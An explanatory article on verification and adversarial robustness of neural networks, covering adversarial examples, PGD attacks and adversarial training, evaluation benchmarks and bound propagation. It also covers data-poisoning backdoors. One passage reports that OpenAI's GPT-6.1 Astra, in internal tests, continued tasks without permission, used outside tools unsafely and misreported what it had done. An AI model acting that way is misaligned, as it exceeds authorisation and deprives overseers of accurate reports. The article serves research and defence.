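# Verifiability and robustness in the foundations of machine learning

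## Why high test accuracy does not settle how a model behaves

Machine learning makes programs from examples. An engineer picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and an optimisation procedure changes the numbers until the function reproduces the examples well. The resulting learned model maps inputs to outputs as any program does, but nobody wrote the rule it follows, and usually nobody can tell what the rule is by reading the weights.

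People who build machine learning models normally judge them by a score on examples kept out of training. Since about 2013, a growing number of researchers have wanted more than a score. Some study verifiability, or whether anyone can prove a statement about what a model will do. Others study robustness, or whether a model's behaviour survives accidental or hostile changes to its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what algorithm it computes.

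### What a test score measures

A classifier for handwritten digits, the usual teaching example, shows both the strength and the limit of a test score. The input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a grey level from 0 to 255, so the model receives 784 numbers. It returns a score for each of the ten digits, and the highest score determines its answer. A small neural network computes these scores in layers. It multiplies the 784 numbers by weights and adds constants to make, say, 100 new numbers. It then applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and combines the 100 results into the ten scores using more weights and constants. The network has 79,510 parameters, and training sets all of them by lowering the average error on some tens of thousands of labelled images. Any weights that fit the examples satisfy this procedure, which contains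 nothing about strokes or loops.

Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples, drawn like the training data, that the model gets right. Suppose an image classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right. The standard error of that 99% is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the true accuracy on similar images very probably lies between 98.8% and 99.2% (a 95% confidence interval). This strong result requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network, but it does require that future images come from the same source as the test images and that nobody used the test images to choose or tune the model.

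But 99% is an average over images, and it doesn't show how the model behaves on small variations of any particular one. Suppose each pixel in an image of a seven can go down by one grey level, stay the same, or go up by one, a change too small to see. This gives 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Pure black and pure white pixels can move only one way, but an image with 600 pure black background pixels still has around 10^268 such variations. A machine that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

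Random testing also has trouble finding ordinary failures that are rare. If one input in a million makes a model fail, 10,000 random tests will miss the problem 99% of the time, and a tester needs about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is acceptable for many products, but not when a single failure has severe consequences or when someone is deliberately looking for bad inputs, because that person doesn't choose inputs at random.

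### Specifications and proofs

A claim about all the neighbours at once covers a set of changed versions of the input, called the perturbation set. This is often all inputs within a distance ε of the original. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel, ε is one grey level in the example above. A specification states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs. For the seven, it could require that "seven" has the highest of the ten scores for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i. Other specifications, such as the rules engineers have written for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, do not concern small changes.

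A verification tool is a program that tries to prove that a given network meets a specification, or to find a counterexample, which is an input for which the network violates the specification. The tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. A tool that always returns "don't know" is sound but useless, while one that enumerates all 10^374 neighbours is sound and complete but too slow to ever finish. Most of the technical work in the field goes into finding tools better than these two. Testing can also find counterexamples, but it can show that none exist only when there are few enough inputs to try them all.

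An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Two further scores, which are easy to confuse, measure how well a classifier resists such changes. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after an attack. Suppose the strongest attack anyone tries finds adversarial examples near 600 of the 9,900 images the classifier gets right. The robust accuracy is then 93%, which is an upper bound on the true robustness because a better attack might break more images. Suppose also that a verification tool proves 8,800 of the images safe over their whole perturbation sets. The certified accuracy is then 88%, which is a lower bound. The other 500 images that survived the attack have not been proved safe.

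The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose the score for "seven" leads every other score by at least 6, and each lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so it can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs. Then no change to the input smaller than 3 units can alter the answer. This proves robustness with little computation, provided that someone can find a constant small enough to be useful.

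All this borrows from formal verification, the older practice of proving properties of hardware and software. Jeannette Wing's review article *Trustworthy AI* (2021) explains what changes when the program is learned. Traditional verification shows that a system M satisfies a property P, often under stated assumptions about an environment E. Wing adds the data D, so the proof also needs explicit assumptions about the data, including data nobody has seen yet. Describing that data is a problem that ordinary programs do not pose. A traditional proof can cover all integers x, for instance, but a vision model only has to work on the distributions of images that occur in the world, not on every conceivable one, and someone must describe those distributions. The description will probably rest on the same assumptions that went into the model. Wing suggests checking it separately with statistical tools,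 or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Both methods still rely on an assumption about the data, but they make it easier for others to challenge.

Deciding what to prove is therefore a separate task from proving it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planning committee included Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, separates defining a system's purpose from assessing whether the system does what was specified.

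### Why researchers began to ask for guarantees

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported the discovery that did most to start the field. Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label of their choosing. They used an optimiser to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty that applied whenever the network failed to give the chosen label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They always found such a change on digit networks, a large photograph classifier and a network trained mostly on video stills, and a person could hardly see it. One of their digit networks had a test error of about 1.6%, yet an average change of roughly 6% of the brightness range per pixel was enough to make it misclassify images. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise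 about sixteen times as strong, which left the digits barely legible. The network was therefore fragile in particular directions rather than in general, and random sampling almost never hits those directions, although an optimiser finds them quickly.

The same changes often fooled other networks, including ones the team had trained on a separate half of the data, so the effect was unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples lie close to nearly every ordinary image but are extremely improbable under the data distribution, so test sets almost never contain them. Other researchers have since offered different explanations, but the conjecture shows how a model can score over 98% on a test set and still fail on images very close to almost every image in it. Wing gives later, more concrete examples, including graffiti that stopped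 a classifier from recognising a stop sign and added noise that caused a benign skin lesion to be classified as malignant.

In the interview that Martineau (2018) published as *3Q*, MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry said nobody had been looking at the worst case because good average-case performance had been hard enough to get. Once that worked, attention moved to the worst case.

Models also fail when there is no adversary. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and once it occurs, the confidence interval computed above does not apply. Madry called the usual assumption that training data represent the real world too optimistic, and gave two medical examples from his colleague David Sontag. In one, a disaster disrupts the flow of records from a hospital's emergency room to its database, and a model that does not account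 for the disruption makes unreliable predictions. In the other, a sceptical radiologist found widespread labelling errors in a large public collection of chest X-rays. This is not really a distribution shift, but it is in a way worse, because if the test labels come from the same faulty process as the training labels, a high score measures agreement with the mistakes. Researchers have since measured how much accuracy models lose under many kinds of shift.

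In aviation and medicine, a system must also be approved before anyone may use it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, describes how learned components disrupt the existing routines. Control engineers traditionally define a safe set of states and show that a system which starts inside the set stays inside it under normal conditions. They can do this for a controller whose equations they wrote. It is much harder when a neural network turns a camera image into steering commands, because the proof would have to cover what the camera might see. In medicine, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration rely on clinical trials and statistical validation. These methods were developed for structured data with few variables, and they are poorly suited to a model whose makers retrain it as new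 patient records arrive. Each new patient may also differ from everyone in the training data. The workshop's list of efforts at standards covers self-driving cars, medical software and aircraft, but its two aerospace entries are a taxonomy and a roadmap, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

Many organisations use models that somebody else trained, on data that somebody else collected. A person who controls a small part of that data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs meeting a secret trigger condition. Test accuracy is almost useless for detecting a backdoor because the test set contains ordinary inputs, which by design never include the trigger, so the sabotaged model scores as well as a clean one. Participants at the Pennsylvania workshop thought that researchers had studied this kind of poisoning too little in robots and in systems that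 operate software tools, where the trigger might cause an action and not just a wrong label. Distrust between supplier and user has also led some researchers to borrow the interactive proof from cryptography, in which a prover makes a claim and a weaker party, the verifier, checks it.

Finally, two models can have the same score and have learned different things. Two digit classifiers with 99% accuracy may disagree on as many as 200 of the 10,000 test images, and the score does not limit how often they disagree on other images. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) measured this for language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices in training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard evaluation. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs in which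 subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Presumably some copies relied on word overlap while others had learned something about word order, and the standard evaluation contained too few cases that separate the two. Some participants at the workshop would go further and call a model unsafe whenever it reaches a correct prediction for wrong reasons. That seems too strict for a spam filter, but it makes more sense for a model that will meet cases unlike its test set, where its behavior depends on those reasons.

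### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The Pennsylvania workshop brought together people who had mostly worked apart. The core group had grants from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and most of them came from control theory and formal methods. Alur's team added specialists in learning theory and language models. The resulting agenda was to make safety a design objective on a par with accuracy, which until now has been the main requirement, with safety inspected afterwards. The participants acknowledged that their own tools have limits. Testing gives no formal guarantee, and nobody has a satisfactory measure of how much of a network's behaviour a test suite covers. Formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly, and it often cannot handle properties that concern the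 meaning of an image or a text. Statistical guarantees scale better but can miss rare events. Monitoring a system while it runs is difficult because there is no correct answer to compare with. According to the report, academics should do this work with public money because companies find it hard to earn anything from safety.

Mathematicians had also begun to organise around the problem. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, proposed to the British research funder ARIA that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful systems safe to use. The University of Sydney hosted a six-week programme late in 2025. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* justifies the programme by how little anyone understands about what neural networks do and how they learn.

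In September 2026, Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded the non-profit Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had won the Fields Medal in July and then announced a move to OpenAI. Critch comes from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, as Jackson notes in *„Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit“*. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, the institute starts with US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work alongside developers of the most advanced models. Its stated aim is to find "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying and reducing the risks of AI. Jackson adds that it is looking for more funders and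 plans to work with OpenAI and other laboratories.

Like the digit classifier, any neural network is a pile of numbers, and Tsimerman wants to know how to extract from those numbers what the network has learned and how it makes decisions, as he put it in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He holds that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence (a system that surpasses human intelligence) safe, and that mathematicians are used to working without the right ideas. In remarks to New Scientist, reported in Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he criticized current practice, describing it roughly as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping once it has been good for long enough. He would prefer strict procedures that prevent a model from carrying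 out certain operations until some other condition holds, though he concedes that this is far easier to say than to do. MAISI's first full research semester doesn't begin until January 2027, so for now it is evidence of what some mathematicians worry about, but not of what mathematics can deliver.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released early in the same month, illustrates the gap between scores and behaviour. It saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. Its score was so close to the maximum that the set can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) listed further records in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, but cautioned that nobody yet knew whether the model could do such work in practice without critical errors.

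On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in being less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and restraint. A benchmark of hard problems rewards persistence without measuring restraint.

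The contrast is between two different models, and a mathematics test is not meant to measure obedience. But the contrast still shows that a near-perfect score in a demanding field is little evidence of how a model behaves outside it. It is also unclear how well the score predicts performance within the field. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers with results from an internal model in October and has already retracted some of them because of mistakes. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier one to set up stronger safeguards.

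### The case for measurement and scale

Many people who build AI systems regard the pursuit of proofs as a sideline, and they have a good case. Nearly all the progress since 2013 has come from larger models, more data and honest measurement on held-out tasks. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation have beaten, by a wide margin, methods that rely on human understanding of the problem. Models saturated a benchmark of research-level mathematics without anyone proving a theorem about them. Guarantees, meanwhile, have mostly covered networks nearer in size to the digit classifier than to the leading models, which may have trillions of parameters. The guaranteed properties are also often not the ones that matter in practice. *Science of Safe AI* criticizes robustness research in vision for concentrating on small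 numerical changes to pixels, rather than the changes that trouble real cameras, which come from rain, fog and things people do to the scene. It also warns that a system built around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that it is less safe.

GPT-6.1 Astra can serve this side too. It was testing that caught the fault, and it did so before release.

Defenders of guarantees generally accept the record. Madry acknowledged that building guarantees into a system means giving something up, and said that studying these tradeoffs was part of his research, but he still thought guarantees necessary for uses such as self-driving cars. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing answers the complaint about size by noting that formal verification of ordinary hardware and software also began with narrow successes, on protocols for keeping computer memory consistent and on bugs in device drivers, and that Intel,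 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon now use it. The precedent is encouraging but only a loose one, because human engineers wrote those systems in parts, with reasons for each part that a proof could follow. Wing herself compares a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no person would write.

The fault found in the shelved model shows that testing is worth doing. It is much weaker evidence of how many faults remain, and weaker still if the model behaves differently under test than in use. How much this matters depends on what causes failures. If they arise more or less at random, from conditions a tester can sample, then measurement is enough and the only question is how many samples the tester can take. If something selects for failures, such as an attacker, a planted trigger or an optimiser that has found a way to score well by the wrong means, then the average over a sample may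 be excellent and have almost no bearing on whether the model fails in use. The 2013 experiments are the clearest demonstration that failures can be selected for in this way. They do not establish how often this happens in practice, and people in the field disagree a great deal about that.

Mike Winer left physics in 2024 for the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit trying to develop mathematical tools for predicting dangerous behaviour from a model's internals. According to a New York Times account relayed by newmoney's *AI*, he puts the chance that his group's work will contribute decisively to preventing a loss of control over AI at 1%, and considers that enough to justify the attempt. Verification can also cover only what someone has formalised, as Wing writes, and more computing power would not remove that limit. A bound on pixel changes is easy to write down, but the requirement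 that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, to stay within what the user has authorised and to report truthfully on what it did, is much harder to turn into a formula over a language model's inputs and outputs. Without such a formula, a verification tool cannot prove that a model meets the requirement.

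## Searching for failures and training against them

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples by running an optimiser against a trained network. Other researchers soon ran the search during training and taught the network the correct label for each example it found. This is still the most successful practical way to make an image classifier robust, but a search can fail to find adversarial examples even when they exist.

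### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss on an image x with correct label y when the network has weights θ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to choose the weights by solving a harder problem:

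min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than ε, so x + δ ranges over the perturbation set of x. The inner maximum finds the allowed change that gives the current network the highest loss on one image. E averages these worst-case losses over images drawn from the data source D, and the outer minimum finds the weights that make this average as small as possible. If S contains only the zero change, this is ordinary training.

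An attacker takes the weights as given and works on the inner problem, while a defender works on the outer one. If the cross-entropy at the worst point is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct label still has more than half of the probability there, so no attack within S, including any not yet invented, can fool the network on that image.

But nobody can compute the inner maximum for networks of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for very small networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximated the maximum with a search.

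### From one step to many

Training relies on backpropagation, a procedure that computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. The same procedure can hold the weights fixed and compute how much the loss would change if each pixel changed a little. These slopes form the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

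x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network once, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and keeps only its sign. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A small calculation shows why this works so well. Suppose that "seven" leads the runner-up by 3 points on the 784-pixel seven, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the lead is a linear function of the pixels, with a slope of either 0.05 or -0.05 for each. If ε is 0.1, changing one pixel can reduce the lead by only 0.005, but changing all 784 can reduce it by 3.92, which is enough to change the answer. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the lead would typically move by about 0.14. This helps explain the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found between random noise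 and aimed changes. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they are close enough to linear for the attack to succeed. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images they altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The slope at the original image may not hold all the way out to distance ε, however, so a single large step can overshoot. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that speed was the purpose of the single-step method, and that it makes no attempt to find the smallest change. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

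xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Much of the work in this area uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Mądry and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255 and took up to 20 steps of 2 levels. A value that starts at 100 can end between 92 and 108. If its slope stays positive, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection cancels every further step. If changes elsewhere in the image reverse the slope, the value moves back down.

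The loss has many separate peaks within a perturbation set, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended in many different places, but with almost the same loss and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

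### Training on what the search finds

Adversarial training runs PGD inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current network, replaces every image with the altered version it found, keeps the correct label, and updates the weights as usual. It then runs a new attack on the updated network for the next batch.

This may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst point moves when the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Its conditions do not quite hold here, since a ReLU is not differentiable at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The support is therefore experimental. In trials by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

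Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The same network therefore looks about ten points more robust when tested with the single-step attack than with twenty steps of PGD. On handwritten digits, with each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.3, an ordinarily trained network had 6.4% accuracy against the single-step attack. An adversarially trained network kept more than 89% accuracy even against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

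These results depended on a strong attack and a large network. A network trained with the single-step attack at large ε learned to recognise the narrow set of images that attack produces, and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training worked on the same design.

The method takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a training iteration with the usual ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Researchers have tried using a single step with a safeguard against the failure just described. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural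 Networks* (2025) compares such methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At the smallest of four perturbation sizes, one single-step method reached 22.68% robust accuracy, about a percentage point less than ten-step training. At the largest size, it fell to zero, while ten-step training reached only 4.13%.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

PGD can fail to fool a network even when the perturbation set contains an adversarial example. This is a modest problem for adversarially trained networks, where the search seems to fall only slightly short of the worst case, but a serious one when a defence interferes with the search.

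Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before the image enters the network. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD can then no longer find the adversarial examples, even though they still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this had happened on a large scale. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed but did not prove robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's own assumptions about the attacker. The two that held both used adversarial training, and one was the network of Mądry and colleagues.

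The attacks were often simple. If a defence rounds the image, the attacker computes the network's real output but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. If a defence transforms the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Other defences first clean the image with a long chain of computation that makes gradients vanish or explode, so the attacker replaces the chain with something simpler when computing the gradient. This attack reduced the accuracy of one such defence, PixelDefend, on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

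Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist only the weakened attack.

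Some simple checks can expose this kind of false confidence. A single-step attack should never beat one with many steps, and an attacker who cannot see the network should never beat one who can. Accuracy should also fall to zero once the attacker may change the image without limit. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed one paper that reported 70% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. An attacker with a limit above 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so the attack used in that test must have been poor.

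Most of these teams had attacked their own defences, but not with attacks built to exploit how each defence worked. Someone hoping to publish a defence has little reason to search hard for its weaknesses.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Athalye and colleagues drew up rules for later evaluations. A paper should state which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows, and make a numerical claim that others can test. It should report on an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. An image should count as robust only if every attack tried on it fails. A defence doesn't make a network more robust if it only slows attacks down, for example by increasing the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten.

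In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even teams trying to follow evaluation guidelines got their evaluations wrong, and built a standard test, AutoAttack, with no parameters for the user to tune. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size. Their version starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

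Cross-entropy causes trouble too. When a network is extremely confident, the slope of this loss is so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero. Anyone can produce the effect by multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein found a defence from 2019 where the gradient vanished for nearly every pixel, and simply dividing the scores by a constant revealed far lower robustness. They proposed a different loss,

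−(z_y − max_i≠y z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out.

AutoAttack runs this improved PGD with each of the two losses. It also runs an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, the drop was more than ten percentage points. They described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

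*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. It excludes networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack is reliable against them. These exclusions keep the ranking meaningful but leave some legitimate defences unranked. The software raises a warning if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does noticeably better than the attacks that do. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

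An adaptive attack also lowered a score near the top of the table. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but according to RobustBench the adaptive attack reduced that to 73.10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool. Running it takes a lot of computing time, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test images and part of the ensemble, and its scores came out about half a point higher than the official ones.

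### The record on CIFAR-10 and its ceiling

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. An ordinary network in the same table classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Four published defences had robust accuracies below 2%. A network by Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had measured themselves, so their evaluation was quite accurate. The best results since then have come mostly from using the same method with larger networks and much more training data, including millions of images made by image generators. The highest robust accuracy passed 59% in 2019, 65% in 2020 and 70% in 2023.

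Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The highest on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, from a network that classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and its usual perturbation limit is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR. By 2023, the most robust medium-sized networks had about 56% robust accuracy on ImageNet and about 76% accuracy on unaltered images. Larger networks trained on more data have since scored higher. Robustness also varies between classes, which these averages don't show. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks were especially easy to fool on images of deer. They also found that networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on blurred or noisy photographs and on images from other sources.

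Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record in 2024 while trying to find out whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained eight networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The team let B and E depend on how realistic the generated images were. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. The fit suggested that the previous record holders had used too large a network and too little data. A network less than a third the size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat theirs by about one point. A larger run then reached 73.71%.

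The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, which the team also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates to roughly a billion times the computation used to set the record. Still, scale alone seems unlikely to close the gap, and theorists have proposed several reasons for it.

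Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the team's best network, to find out what accounts for the ceiling. The people labelled only about 64% of them correctly. The team judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer showed the class on its label. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, such as an altered horse that people also took for another animal. If people correctly labelled all the test images that had not fooled the network, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

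The percentages may be rough, because there were only three viewers, all authors, and an attack on a different network would have led to different images. But the finding still means that part of the remaining failure lies in the specification. Researchers chose 8/255 assuming that no change so small could alter what an image shows, which is sometimes false for tiny photographs. Without the invalid images, the record network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so most of the gap is still a failure of the network.

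Progress on the leaderboard has stopped since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 network first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, none of them published after 2024. The method may be close to its practical limit, or researchers may have moved on to other problems.

Nearly all of these scores are only upper bounds on true robustness, but RobustBench also lists a small network from 2020 whose makers proved that it classifies 32.24% of test images correctly under every allowed change. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robustness is known to within half a percentage point. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

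## Computing bounds on a network's outputs

Even a strong attack can miss an adversarial example. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network that classifies digits. They let each pixel change by up to 0.1 and ran 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, and the network still correctly classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two. To rule out such images, a verification tool has to cover all the allowed perturbations at once. The way that requires the least computation is to calculate bounds that the network's outputs cannot exceed.

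### Why a loose enclosure can still prove a property

The set of outputs that a network can produce on a perturbation set usually has a complicated shape, so a tool can compute an enclosure, a simpler and larger set that contains every possible output. If every point in the enclosure meets the specification, so does every output of the network. Suppose the lead of "seven" over "one" is always at least 2. A tool that can only show that the lead stays above 0.1 has still proved that no allowed change makes the network classify the seven as a one. Nine such bounds, one for each wrong digit, prove that no allowed change makes the network misclassify the image.

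If the tool can only show that the lead stays above -1, the result is inconclusive, because there may be an adversarial example or the enclosure may just be too large. The methods in this section are therefore sound but not complete.

The size of the enclosure strongly affects how much a tool can prove. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool whose enclosures consist of a central point plus variable amounts of several directions, with linear limits on those amounts. One test allowed small changes to the weights in one layer of a digit-recognition network, rather than to the pixels. The tool proved 69 of 100 images safe, while an earlier method proved 13 on the same network. Neither method determined whether its remaining images were safe.

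Rounding can also undermine soundness. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round them, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A bound that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail for the network as it runs on a computer.

### Interval bound propagation

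Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, starting at the input and moving forward one layer at a time. For a linear layer, which turns a list of numbers x into Wx + b, Gowal and colleagues describe each input range by its centre μ and its radius r. The new centres and radii are

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. Each output lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For example, a weight of -3 on an input that can vary by 0.1 either way adds 0.3 to the radius of the output. The formula adds up these contributions as if every input could take its worst value at the same time.

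A ReLU's output never decreases when its input increases, so the ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

A network with two ReLUs shows what intervals lose. Let x lie between -1 and 1, and let

y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)

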